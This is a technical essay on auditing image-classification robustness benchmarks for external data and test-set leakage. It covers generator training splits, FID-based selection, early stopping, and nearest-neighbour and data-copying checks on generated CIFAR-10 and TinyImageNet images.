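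A generator trained on ImageNet is external for CIFAR-10 under the information rule, and the overlap between the two datasets adds a leakage problem. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) used a trained duplicate detector and found 137 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images in ImageNet's training set, along with 229 of CIFAR-100's. The effect on ordinary accuracy was small. The best network, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, scored 98.04% on the full CIFAR-10 test set and 98.02% without the duplicates. On CIFAR-100, removing the duplicates lowered the score from 87.7% to 87.5%, although accuracy on the duplicates was 95.63%. These networks had trained directly on the duplicated photographs. A generator would pass on only what it had retained of them, so these figures don't show how much the overlap would raise robust accuracy for a classifier trained on generated images.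 Text-to-image models raise the same problem, but their training sets are far larger and outsiders often cannot search them.

Classifiers trained on outside data are easy to overlook because they add no images. A label for one of ten classes carries at most log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, so one million pseudo-labels can carry up to 415 kilobytes of information from the data the labelling classifier learned from. A competitor limited to 50,000 labelled images doesn't have this information, even though most of it will be ordinary knowledge about what frogs and trucks look like. Filtering can also bring in outside information, because what the filter has learned affects which images are kept. Gowal and colleagues avoided the problem by training their labelling classifier on the original training split.

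The FID case is the least serious. FID uses the Inception network, which was trained on ImageNet, so every score depends on outside photographs, but a score that is only reported has no effect on the classifier. For CIFAR-100 and the house-number dataset SVHN, Wang and colleagues used FID to decide which version of their generator to keep. This lets a little outside information reach the classifier, since choosing among 100 versions conveys less than seven bits. They describe computing FID against the original training images, which keeps the test set out of the choice.

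### The TinyImageNet case

A pipeline can break the information rule even when its designers accept the rule, as happened with TinyImageNet. Gowal and colleagues write that they limit themselves to generators "solely trained on the original train set", because they are studying robustness without external data. They did this for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but not for TinyImageNet, which contains 64 × 64 versions of ImageNet photographs in 200 of the 1,000 categories, with 500 training images per category. There, they report using a DDPM trained on ImageNet and restricting its output to the 200 categories. Robust accuracy rose from 21.56% to 26.66%, and clean accuracy from 51.56% to 60.95%.

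They disclosed the generator's source, so the fault is a general statement that doesn't cover all the experiments. But that fault matters to anyone who cites the five-point gain as evidence for generators trained only on the training set. ImageNet has about 1,200 training photographs per category, or roughly 240,000 in the 200 categories that TinyImageNet uses, while TinyImageNet has 100,000. The generator had therefore learned from more than twice as many photographs of the relevant objects, as well as from photographs in 800 other categories.

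Whether a generator is external depends on the benchmark as well as the generator. The same paper also tests on ImageNet itself, again using a DDPM trained on ImageNet. The generator is not external in this case because it was trained on the benchmark's own data. The gain was much smaller, from 44.44% to 45.30%.

Wang and colleagues ran the missing comparison two years later. They trained one EDM on TinyImageNet's training set alone and got a second, already trained on ImageNet, from EDM's developers. For each model, they trained a 28-layer classifier for 400 epochs using one million images the model had generated.

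| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline from Gowal and colleagues) | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| EDM trained on TinyImageNet only | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| EDM trained on ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

The training-set-only generator added 1.84 points of robust accuracy, and the ImageNet generator added 9.74. About four-fifths of the larger gain came with the switch to a generator trained on outside photographs. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since batches were 40% real in one run and 20% real in the other. The ImageNet model may also be a better generator for reasons unrelated to its data. Still, a difference of almost eight points is hard to attribute to the mixing ratio. Wang and colleagues state that they use no external datasets, and they name TinyImageNet as the exception.

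Whether the ImageNet generators also leaked the test set depends on where TinyImageNet's evaluation images came from. The labels of its official test set are not public. As *Comparative Analysis of Lightweight CNNs for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) explains, researchers can instead use the labelled validation set, which has 50 images in each of the 200 categories. Gowal and colleagues describe their scores as test-set accuracies, but they presumably used these 10,000 validation images.

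Neither robustness paper states which part of ImageNet these images came from. Recht and colleagues describe ImageNet as having 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The validation split averages 50 images per category, so TinyImageNet's creators could have reused it for their 200 categories. The matching number is suggestive but not conclusive, because they could also have set aside 50 training images per category. They also needed images for the official test set, and ImageNet's validation split is too small to supply 50 per category for both.

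If the evaluation images came from ImageNet's training split, the generators trained on the test images themselves, with their correct labels and, in the DDPM's case, at the same 64 × 64 resolution. Information about the test images could then leak directly into the generated data. The 10,000 images would make up only 0.8% of the generators' training data, so any inflation of the score would depend on how well the generators had memorized individual photographs. If the evaluation images came from the validation split, a generator trained on the training split would not have seen them, apart from any duplicates between the splits. The source of the photographs would then differ slightly between training and evaluation, which could change the score but would not be leakage. Recht and colleagues note that ImageNet's training images came from several search engines, while its validation images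 came almost entirely from Flickr.

The accuracies aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, because training on 240,000 relevant photographs could produce much higher accuracy than training on 100,000 even without leakage. An auditor could compare the images directly by shrinking ImageNet's training photographs to 64 × 64 and checking each evaluation image against the roughly 1,200 photographs in its category. This would take only about 12 million comparisons, but the search would have to allow for near-duplicates, since different resizing software produces slightly different pixels. A second search through ImageNet's validation split would test the alternative. Until someone reports the results, the 26.66% and 31.30% scores involve external data and may also involve leakage.

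### External data and leakage are separate faults

External data affects which models a score may be compared with. A classifier that used an ImageNet generator has an unfair advantage over one limited to TinyImageNet, but its score can still accurately estimate how it would do on new images. Leakage makes that estimate unreliable. In the notation above, external data means the pipeline has an input *E*, while leakage means *f* depends on *T*.

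The *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) shows how a benchmark can permit outside data with little risk of leakage. The organizers expected competitors to train on TinyImageNet but collected the evaluation images themselves. They released 500 for development and kept 4,500 secret until the competition ended. Images from a generator trained on ImageNet would have been external data, but they could have leaked the secret images only if ImageNet already contained them. The organizers also reserved 500 of the secret images for the final evaluation, so competitors could not use intermediate results to tune their models to those images.

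Leakage without external data usually comes from choices made using test results. Wang and colleagues compared seven values of β, a setting that controls how strongly their training loss favours robustness over clean accuracy. They list the test accuracy for each value and use the best, β = 5, in their CIFAR experiments. It scored 63.35%, 0.06 points ahead of the next best. If they based the choice on those test scores, a small amount of information about the test set entered the pipeline without any outside image, label or network. The bound for choosing among fixed classifiers limits the resulting bias to about one point for seven options, and the tiny differences between neighbouring values suggest the effect was far smaller. A worse version of this mistake is easy to make with TinyImageNet, because its validation set is also used as a test set. The 2025 comparison of lightweight networks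 avoided it by setting aside 10% of the training images for model selection.

Test data can also leak through duplicates between the splits. Training a generator on all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would be much more serious. The 10,000 test images lie outside the training split, so they count as external data under the information rule. But an author who took "external" to mean "from another dataset" could truthfully report using no external datasets, even though the generator had trained on the entire test set.

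## Tracing every component that touched data

An auditor can't rely on a paper's statement about external datasets and has to find out which images influenced each component.

Some components could pass on far more information about the test set than others. A generator can store whole images in its weights. A filter that keeps one million of five million generated images can convey up to 3.6 million bits, or about 450 kilobytes, through its choice of images. Picking the best of 100 finished classifiers conveys less than seven bits. An audit should therefore start with the weights, although in the leading CIFAR-10 papers, information from the test set enters mostly through the choice of settings.

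| Component | What it may depend on | How to find out | What a fault does to the test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator weights | Training split | Ask the developers; read the code that loads the data | Can inflate it a lot if the generator memorized test images |
| Choice of generator checkpoint | Training split | Recompute the FID reference statistics | Inflates it very slightly |
| Labelling classifier | Training split | Read its training code; check its test accuracy | Inflates it if the labels of generated images reveal test labels |
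| Filter | Training split | Trace the filter's weights; compare image counts before and after | Inflates it if the filter favours copies of test images |
| Mixing ratio and other settings | Validation images | See which split the tuning tables report | Inflates it slightly |
| Early stopping | Validation images | See which images the training loop evaluates | Inflates it slightly, but can distort comparisons between methods by several points |
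| Final model choice | Validation images | Ask how many models the authors trained and how they chose | Inflates it by about a point at worst for 100 models |

### Generator weights

Developers of a public generator may have no classifier to test, so they have less reason to hold out the test split. Rebuffi and colleagues used public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) for two of their generators, the DDPM and VDVAE. They confirmed with the developers of both that the checkpoints were trained only on the CIFAR-10 training split. Other researchers who use public weights could make the same check.

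Code is better evidence of which data a component used than anyone's recollection. The appendix to the paper by Gowal and colleagues includes the program that fitted their Gaussian generator. The program loads the training split by name, as one batch of 50,000 images, so readers can check for themselves which data it used. For a diffusion model, an auditor would find the dataset path in the training command and count the images there. A count of 60,000 would mean that someone had merged the training and test splits.

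Written descriptions can contradict each other. For TinyImageNet, one footnote lists the generator as a DDPM trained on ImageNet, while another in the same appendix lists a class-conditional StyleGAN2. The main text agrees with the first, which is probably right, but the released images would be a safer guide than either footnote.

Some generators also have more than one network. Bartoldson and colleagues drew 100 million images from each of three generators for their record-setting model. One generator used discriminator guidance, in which a second network, trained to tell real images from generated ones, steers the denoising. The second network has its own weights and training data, so it needs the same check.

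### Generator checkpoints and FID

Training a generator produces many checkpoints, and developers usually keep the one with the lowest FID. The FID formula uses only the mean and covariance of the real images' Inception features, called the reference statistics. Inception produces 2,048 features per image, so these statistics contain about 2.1 million distinct numbers. Developers often save them in a file and reuse it, and later users may not know which split the statistics came from.

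The training images are the right reference for computing FID, and Wang and colleagues used them. Gowal and colleagues kept the version of BigGAN with the best FID but don't state which split they used as the reference. An auditor can settle such cases by recomputing the mean and covariance from the training images and comparing them with the saved reference statistics.

Choosing a generator checkpoint by its FID against the test images would leak a little information about them. Picking one of 50 checkpoints conveys at most ln 50, or 3.9 natural units of information, which by the bound given earlier limits the bias to 1.4 points on 10,000 test images. The real effect would almost certainly be much smaller, because FID uses only averages over the whole test set, and matching those slightly better gives a classifier almost no help with any particular image. The leak could be larger if a developer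 trained the generator to lower its FID against the test images, because every update would then use all 2.1 million of those averages.

FID computed against the training images improves when the generator copies them, but the copying biases the test score only if some of the copied images are also in the test set.

Using test images to make a choice does little harm when one option is clearly better. Gowal and colleagues compared their generators partly by how close the generated images came to test images, and the DDPM did best. But it also beat the runner-up, StyleGAN2, by 2.56 points in robust accuracy, so any other test set would probably have led to the same choice. Wang and colleagues list both FID and robust test accuracy for eight different numbers of denoising steps. Twenty steps was best on both, so they could have made the choice using only FID against the training images.

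### Labelling classifiers and filters

The labelling classifier should learn only from the training split, and its test accuracy is a quick way to check this. The classifier that Gowal and colleagues used scored 95.68%, getting 432 test images wrong. A large network trained on the test images and their labels would normally get nearly all of them right. The score is also close to what similar networks achieve from the training split alone. A small part of the test set could still have been included, so an auditor should also read the training code.

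Choosing a labelling classifier by its test accuracy is technically a fault, but the effect is tiny. Switching to a labelling classifier that was 21 points less accurate, as described earlier, lowered a 28-layer network's robust accuracy by only 2.58 points, so a classifier whose test accuracy was overstated by a few tenths of a point would make no measurable difference.

Filters are easier to miss, because a paper may mention them only in an appendix. Rebuffi and colleagues drew five million images from each generator, scored them with the labelling classifier and kept the 100,000 most confidently classified images per class. This selection raised the FID of the DDPM's images from 3.28 to 6.84, perhaps because confidently classified images are less varied. For their smaller runs, Wang and colleagues filtered images with a classifier that was also trained on the CIFAR-10 training set and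 scored 96.15% on the test set.

It is unclear whether the filter affected the DDPM results that Gowal and colleagues report. They describe filtering only the BigGAN and VDVAE images, and drawing DDPM images until each class had 100,000. But for networks of two sizes trained on DDPM images, the two papers report the same clean and robust accuracies to two decimal places, which suggests they describe the same models. However, one paper reports training for 800 epochs and the other for 400. Using the filter would not leak test data, since it was trained only on training images, but an auditor would need the released images to establish what the classifiers were trained on.

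Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, avoided the problem by not filtering. They worked on certified defences, which come with a proof that no permitted change to an image can alter the classifier's prediction. They picked one million of Wang and colleagues' five million images at random, partly to avoid bias from the filtering classifier. For a network called SortNet, the random million raised certified accuracy from 37.44% to 41.51%, and all five million raised it to 41.71%. So generated images can help without filtering, at least for certified defences.

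### The mixing ratio and other settings

Authors should tune the ratio of real to generated images, like any other setting, on validation images held out from the training split. Rebuffi and colleagues state that they did so. Altstidl and colleagues found in a preliminary experiment that 30% real images worked best, but they don't say which images they evaluated on.

Wang and colleagues used test accuracy to choose whether 20% or 30% of the images in each batch would be real in their large runs. Using 20% gave higher accuracy in three comparisons, by 0.20, 0.13 and 0.05 points. They also chose a value for label smoothing, which trains the classifier to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label. The chosen value, 0.1, scored 63.35% on the test set, and the next best scored 63.27%. Five training runs with identical settings had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so most of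 these differences could easily be noise.

Two ratios, five label-smoothing values and the seven values of β discussed earlier make 70 combinations, and choosing among them can bias the score by at most 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues beat the previous record without outside data by 4.58 points, so these choices can't explain most of the gain.

Later papers can inherit settings that someone else tuned on the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues took β and label smoothing from Wang and colleagues, then chose learning rates and batch sizes by accuracy on attacked test images. They also fitted their scaling laws to test results from 233 combinations of model and dataset, and used the laws to choose the size of their record-setting model. Strictly, all of this breaks the independence premise. The scaling laws probably leak very little, since they are smooth curves with few parameters, fitted to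 many runs. Luck shared by all the runs also has little effect on which model size looks best.

### Early stopping

Robust overfitting can make a classifier's score depend heavily on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured this on CIFAR-10 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% and fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

Rice and colleagues found that some published results came from choosing the checkpoint that performed best on the test set. One was the result for TRADES, a 2019 training loss that most of the papers discussed here have since adopted. Researchers had regarded its reported robust accuracy of 56.6% as a substantial advance over ordinary adversarial training, but the apparent advance came from stopping only TRADES early. Its robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues ran it to the end. Ordinary adversarial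 training reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack when they chose its best test checkpoint too.

Rice and colleagues write that stopping by test performance "leaks test set information". To measure the effect, they held out 1,000 training images and used them to choose when to stop. The chosen checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on that set. If the two checkpoints were equally good, choosing on the test set inflated the score by only 0.2 points. This was only one comparison on one small network, but a small effect is plausible because neighbouring checkpoints get mostly the same images wrong. Unequal stopping is a more serious problem because it can shift a comparison by about eight points.

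The later papers follow their advice to use a validation set. Gowal et al. and Rebuffi et al. each used a 40-step PGD attack on 1,024 images to choose the checkpoint. Wang et al. did the same with the first 1,024 images of the training set.

### Validation images that the generator has seen

A validation score is reliable only if no part of the pipeline has learned from the validation set. Keeping the 1,024 validation images out of the robust classifier's training set is not enough if the generator and the labelling classifier were fitted to all 50,000 training images, including those 1,024. Some generated images may then resemble the validation images more closely than they would resemble new ones, and training the robust classifier on them may inflate its validation score.

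If leakage raised every checkpoint's score equally, it wouldn't change which checkpoint is selected, but selection gets worse if some gain more than others. Later checkpoints have had more time to fit the generated images, so they might gain most, and training would then stop too late.

The validation images come from the training split, so the choice of checkpoint still depends only on the training set and random numbers. The reported model may be slightly worse than the best one available, but its test score is still an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

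This fault occurred in the work by Wang and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 generator was a public checkpoint. Its developers could not have known which 1,024 images someone else would later set aside. The fault very probably occurred in the two earlier papers too. Gowal and colleagues write that they trained the generator and labelling classifier on all 50,000 images, and the printed code confirms this for the Gaussian generator. Neither paper states where its validation images came from, but they presumably came from the training split, as they did for Rice and colleagues.

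The consequences were small, because early stopping matters little when generated images are plentiful. Without generated images, the final checkpoint scored 9.68 points lower on the test set than the one Wang and colleagues chose using validation images. With 20 million generated images, the chosen and final checkpoints differed by at most 0.29 points across six training lengths. Even an uninformative validation set would have done little damage there, provided the chosen checkpoint was near the end of training.

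A stricter pipeline would train the generator and labelling classifier on only the other 48,976 images, which means retraining the generator instead of using a public checkpoint. Having enough generated images makes it easier to drop early stopping and report the final checkpoint.

### Choosing the final model by test score

Gowal and colleagues trained two models for each setting and kept the one that did better on 1,024 validation images. At 70% robust accuracy, a score on that many images has a standard error of 1.4 points, but the two models differed by only about 0.12 points on the test set on average. The choice between them was therefore close to random, though it involved no test data.

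Choosing by test score has a cost that is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a team trains 100 classifiers that all have a true robust accuracy of 70%, and that their errors on the test images are independent of one another. As calculated earlier, each score on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.46 points. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected score of the winner is

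70% + 2.51 × 0.458 points ≈ 71.15%

The winner looks about 1.15 points better than it is, and on a new test set its expected score would be 70% again. The excess grows slowly with the number of models, from 0.26 points for the better of two to 0.71 for the best of ten and 1.49 for the best of 1,000.

Real classifiers tend to make errors on the same hard images, which reduces the bias. If each pair of the 100 models disagrees on 1,000 test images, about 0.22 points of each model's standard error is independent of the other models, and the rest is shared by all of them. The excess is then 2.51 × 0.22, or about 0.56 points. The bias also shrinks if one model is truly better than the others, because it would probably score highest on any test set.

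When authors publish every result, readers can judge the effect of picking the highest one. Altstidl and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 69.05% for a network called LOT, under a different limit on the attacker's changes. This is the highest of 27 results with generated images, covering three network sizes, three training lengths and three pool sizes. The same network trained for the same time with the other two pool sizes scored 69.03% and 68.93%, so picking the maximum probably added very little.

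The same arithmetic shows how much of the CIFAR-10 record could be due to selection. Bartoldson and colleagues made 238 training runs for their study. If their record model were just the luckiest of 238 equally good, independent classifiers, its score would be about 1.2 points too high. The model scored 3.02 points above the 2023 record. They would have had to choose from tens of billions of such classifiers to get a lead that large by luck alone.

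## Running a nearest-neighbour check on generated images

Outsiders may not have the code and records needed to trace a pipeline, but the generated images are often public, and anyone can then compare them with the test set. A nearest-neighbour check finds the closest real image to each generated image, then counts how many of these neighbours are training images and how many are test images. The published version is quick to run but can detect only very large-scale copying. Finding a few copied test images requires searching all the generated images for close matches to each test image.

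### The procedure

The CIFAR-10 comparison by Gowal and colleagues, whose DDPM result appeared earlier, went as follows:

1. Take 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, with equal numbers from each class, and all 10,000 test images.
2. Pass these 20,000 images through the Inception network and keep the 2,048 features from its last pooling layer.
3. Reduce each image to 100 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the features vary most.
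4. Take 10,000 generated images, also balanced across classes, and process them with the same network and the same PCA projection.
5. For each generated image, find the closest of the other 29,999 images by Euclidean distance.
6. Report the shares of these neighbours that are training images, test images and other generated images.

The training, test and generated sets need to be the same size. If all 50,000 training images were included, they would supply about five times as many neighbours as the test images, even if the generator had memorized nothing. With 10,000 images in each set, a perfect generator's images would have about a third of their neighbours in each, because all 30,000 images would come from the same distribution.

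### Results with Inception features

The table gives the results for five generators and for mixup, an augmentation that blends two training images into one.

| Images | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Neighbour of the same kind | Training minus test, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixup | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% | 89 |
| Gaussian blurs | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | −1.5 |
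| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | −0.3 |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 0.3 |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 1.2 |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 0.2 |

If most generated images have another generated image as their nearest neighbour, they are either far from real photographs or too similar to each other. Only 35 of the 10,000 Gaussian blurs had a real photograph as their nearest neighbour. The DDPM's images came closest to the ideal, in which a third of the nearest neighbours come from each set.

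The last column shows whether the difference between the two splits could be chance. Only generated images with a real neighbour matter here. Suppose *a* of them have a training neighbour and *b* have a test neighbour. If both outcomes are equally likely and the neighbours are independent, the difference *a* − *b* has a standard error of √(*a* + *b*). For StyleGAN2 this gives

(2,813 − 2,722) / √5,535 = 91 / 74.4 ≈ 1.2

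A gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 22% of the time. Gowal and colleagues interpret the gap as "a slight memorization of the training set", but the evidence for that is weak.

The matches are not independent, because one real image can be the closest match for many generated ones. The 10,000 DDPM images had only 4,907 different nearest training images, compared with about 6,300 expected from random matching. The true standard errors are therefore somewhat larger than those in the table. An auditor who has the individual matches can avoid this problem with a permutation test, which keeps the matches fixed, shuffles the labels "training" and "test" among the 20,000 real images, and recomputes the gap. After a thousand shuffles, the share with a gap at least as large as the observed one estimates the probability of getting such a gap by chance.

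### Results with LPIPS

An earlier version of the check, by Rebuffi and colleagues, used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) instead of Inception features. LPIPS compares images by their activations in several layers of another network, VGG. This gives 124,928 numbers per image, which Rebuffi and colleagues also reduced to 100. Gowal and colleagues later repeated the LPIPS check.

| Images | Run | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Training minus test, in standard errors |
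|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | Rebuffi and colleagues | 49.81% | 50.19% | −0.4 |
| Real test images | Rebuffi and colleagues | 50.02% | 49.98% | 0.0 |
| Photographs from Tiny Images | Rebuffi and colleagues | 30.12% | 29.20% | 1.2 |
| VDVAE | Rebuffi and colleagues | 6.71% | 5.76% | 2.7 |
| BigGAN | Rebuffi and colleagues | 11.53% | 10.51% | 2.2 |
| DDPM | Rebuffi and colleagues | 21.79% | 20.16% | 2.5 |
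| VDVAE | Gowal and colleagues | 6.52% | 5.71% | 2.3 |
| BigGAN | Gowal and colleagues | 11.69% | 9.55% | 4.6 |
| DDPM | Gowal and colleagues | 31.20% | 26.39% | 6.3 |

The rows for real images serve as controls. Under LPIPS, real training images are as close to test images as to other training images, so the metric isn't biased toward either split. The Tiny Images photographs have a gap of 0.92 points, almost the same as StyleGAN2's 0.91 points with Inception features. No generator produced these photographs, so their similar gap is another reason not to treat the StyleGAN2 result as evidence of memorization.

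The DDPM results are harder to attribute to chance. In the earlier run, the gap is 1.63 points, or about 2.5 standard errors, which would occur by chance roughly once in 80 tries. In the later run, it is 4.81 points, or 6.3 standard errors, and chance would be very unlikely to explain it even if the true standard error were 50% larger. The two runs used different selections of DDPM images, which may explain why the gap grew. LPIPS ranks the generators similarly to Inception but does not show the same balance between the splits, although Gowal and colleagues write that the two measures lead to similar conclusions.

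### What an excess on either side would mean

An excess of training neighbours suggests that the generator's images lie closer to its training photographs than to new ones. This mild form of memorization biases the test score only if some of the memorized images are also in the test set.

An excess of test neighbours would be more worrying, because a generator trained only on the training set should not produce images that are systematically closer to the test images. The auditor should first repeat the check with a different 10,000 training images, in case the first selection was unrepresentative. If the excess persists, one of the premises of the independence proof is probably false.

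A balanced result does not rule out leakage, because a generator trained on both splits, all 60,000 images, would also produce balanced shares. Detecting this fault requires a third set of real images that the generator cannot have been trained on.

### How much copying the check can miss

The comparison includes only a fifth of the training images, so a copied training image has a one in five chance of being compared with its original. Gowal and colleagues write that a generator that memorized the training set would have 100% of its neighbours there, but that would be true only if every memorized image were in the comparison. Under the procedure above, a generator that only output random training images would have somewhat over 40% of its neighbours in the training set and somewhat over 20% in the test set, because most of its copies would have no original to match and would behave like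 new photographs. Mixup reached 90% because the blended images evidently came from the same 10,000 training images used in the comparison.

If a share *q* of the generated images are copies of training images, the gap grows by about *q*/5. For the DDPM, the gap's standard error is 0.76 points, so a gap of two standard errors would require about 7.6% of the sample to be copies. The LPIPS gap of 4.81 points would require 24%, which is implausible. More likely, many DDPM images are slightly closer to training images without being copies.

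The check is more sensitive to copied test images because it includes the whole test set, but copies would still have to make up about 1.5% of the sample for the check to detect them. In a set of 50 million images, that is 750,000 copies, or 75 for every test image.

Rarer copies would probably not be in the sample at all. Suppose one generated image in 100,000 is a copy of a test image. A sample of 10,000 contains 0.1 copies on average, and the chance that it contains none is

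(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

The full set of 50 million would contain about 500 copies, and a set of 300 million about 3,000.

Real generators can copy far too rarely for the check to detect but still produce many copies in total. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, and generated about a million images from them. They found copies of 1,280 different training images, or at least one copy per 820 generated images. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 generated images would contain about 12 copies, and two or three of the originals would be among the 10,000 training images. The rate may be lower for generators trained on the full split.

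Comparing generated images with the whole training set helps. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, demonstrated the problem with subsets on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they used only 10,000 training images in a standard nearest-neighbour test, the generators that copied most scored closest to the ideal. Their own test measures the distance from each generated image to its nearest training image, then does the same for real images that the generator has not seen. If *U* is the number of pairs in which the generated image is farther from the training set than the unseen one, with *m* generated and *n* unseen images, then

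*Z* = (*U* − *mn*/2) / √(*mn*(*m* + *n* + 1)/12)

A *Z* far below zero indicates copying. With 10,000 images of each kind, about 1.6% of the generated images would have to be exact copies to lower *Z* by two. This test is nearly five times as sensitive to copied training images as the balance check, but it still can't detect copying at a rate of one in 100,000.

Meehan and colleagues also run the test separately in different regions of the feature space, because a generator can copy training images in one region and produce poor images in another. One MNIST generator had a *Z* of −8.54 in one region and +3.30 in another, which could partly cancel out in an overall score. Dividing the space requires many unseen images. For a BigGAN trained on ImageNet, they had only 50 unseen images per class, enough for three regions.

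A score for a whole dataset can reveal little about individual copies, as work on synthetic faces shows. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) adapted the test by Meehan and colleagues into a measure called Scaled Overlap. It compares how close synthetic faces are to their nearest real faces with how close real faces are to the nearest real face of a different person. A score of 50 means the two are equally close, and a higher score suggests leakage. One dataset, CemiFace, scored 53.7 for individual images. By inspecting the closest pairs, the researchers found that five of the 55 images for each supposedly synthetic person were copies of real photographs. These copies made up 9% of the dataset, but removing them lowered the score only to 49.

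The result of a balance check also doesn't depend on the size of the generated set. In *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models*, Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026) studied generators of bank and hospital records. They measured the share of generated records that were closer to a training record than to a held-out one, much like comparing training and test neighbours. They also ran membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Generating more records made the attacks more successful, but the share hardly changed. They think this is probably because the generator's distribution stays the same however many records it produces. For image benchmarks, a balanced sample is therefore equally weak evidence against rare copies whether the full set has one million images or 300 million.

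### Choosing a distance

Pixel distance is the simplest choice, and it needs no pretrained network. Its main weakness is that plain images are close to one another. Nasr and colleagues measured the root-mean-square difference between pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1, and first tried counting any generated image within 0.05 of a training image as a copy. Nearly all the matches were blue skies or green landscapes. They then divided the distance by a measure of how crowded the image's surroundings are:

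calibrated distance = *d*(*g*, *x*) / (0.5 × average distance from *g* to its 50 nearest training images)

Here *g* is the generated image and *x* is the training image it might copy. A value below 1 means that *x* is less than half as far from *g* as those 50 images are on average. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it was not a copy, because many other skies were about as close. Another generated image was a copy. It was 0.07 from its nearest training image, and almost all other training images were more than 0.2 away. An auditor checking for test-set leakage can use test images in place of training images in the formula. Pixel distance changes a lot when a picture shifts by a pixel or two, so the search should include small shifts, as well as mirror images.

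Features from neural networks are less affected by such changes, but some are much more reliable than others for matching altered copies to their originals. Augmented images are a useful test because each one is known to derive from a training image. For Cutout, which blanks out part of a training image, 94.15% of augmented images had a training image as their nearest neighbour with LPIPS, compared with 65.46% with Inception features. For CutMix, the figures were 84.04% and 60.30%. These results come from two papers, which may have used different augmentation settings, but the differences are large. LPIPS is probably better for finding copies, so the training excess it showed for the DDPM deserves more weight than the balance found with Inception features. Gowal and colleagues themselves call Euclidean distance between Inception features inaccurate.

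CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same feature space, is another common choice. *Safer Prompts* (2025) treats a cosine similarity above 0.85 between CLIP features as a sign of high risk of copyright infringement. CLIP features reflect what pictures show as well as how they look, so two different photographs of similar trucks may count as a match. Nasr and colleagues found that CLIP could not reliably identify copies on CIFAR-10.

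Copy-detection networks such as SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) are designed for this task. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) brought copy-detection methods to the study of diffusion models. A newer detector, in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026), combines CLIP features with patch and texture features. Its evaluation set has about 1,200 image pairs but only about 25 exact or nearly exact copies, so any detection rate measured on those copies could be off by 10 points or more. SSCD and the newer detector both target images much larger than CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels, so an auditor should test them on altered CIFAR-10 images before relying on them.

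The choice of network can determine the result. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared HyperFace, a synthetic face dataset, with CelebA, a dataset of real faces. Under the same rule for what counts as a match, one face-recognition network flagged 0.3% of the synthetic images and another flagged 97.4%. They average the similarities from five networks to reduce the effect of any one network's errors. For CIFAR-10, a practical compromise is to find candidates with LPIPS or copy-detection features, then compare them by calibrated pixel distance. The second stage should not use PCA, since it may discard the small details that distinguish a copy from a similar picture.

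### Searching from every test image

A search for leaked test images should take each of the 10,000 test images and find its closest match in the full generated set. This gives a distance for every image that affects the benchmark score, and searching the full set includes copies that a small sample would miss. For 50 million generated images, the search involves 500 billion comparisons. If each image's features are stored as 100 numbers, the full set takes up 20 gigabytes. A GPU can make the comparisons in minutes, though computing the features takes much longer.

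It is hard to choose the similarity threshold above which a generated image counts as leaked. Two unrelated photographs may rarely be similar, but a search over millions of images finds the most similar pair. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used a threshold that one pair of different people in 1,000 should exceed by chance. A synthetic face compared with 494,000 real ones would then have about 494 false matches. Under this rule, practically every image in all nine synthetic datasets appeared to leak from two large collections of real faces, even where the generator had never used those collections, an effect they call phantom leakage.

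Real images that the generator has never seen provide a better threshold. The auditor searches the same generated set for their closest matches, which shows how close a match can be without leakage. *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (2025) uses a ratio of this kind to study leakage of training records. Applied to test images, it becomes

*r* = *d*ₐ(test images to generated images) / *d*ₐ(unseen images to generated images)

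where *d*ₐ is a chosen percentile of the nearest distances. A low percentile, such as the first, is best, because usually only a small share of records is at risk. A ratio well below 1 suggests that some test images have suspiciously close matches.

Both distances in this ratio are to the same generated set, so its size affects both. *ReMIA* (2026) describes another common measure, the share of training records that are closer to a generated record than to a held-out one. A value significantly above 50% counts as leakage. This works only if the generated and held-out sets are the same size, because nearest neighbours get closer as a set grows. With 50 million generated images and 10,000 held-out ones, the share would be far above 50% even without any copying.

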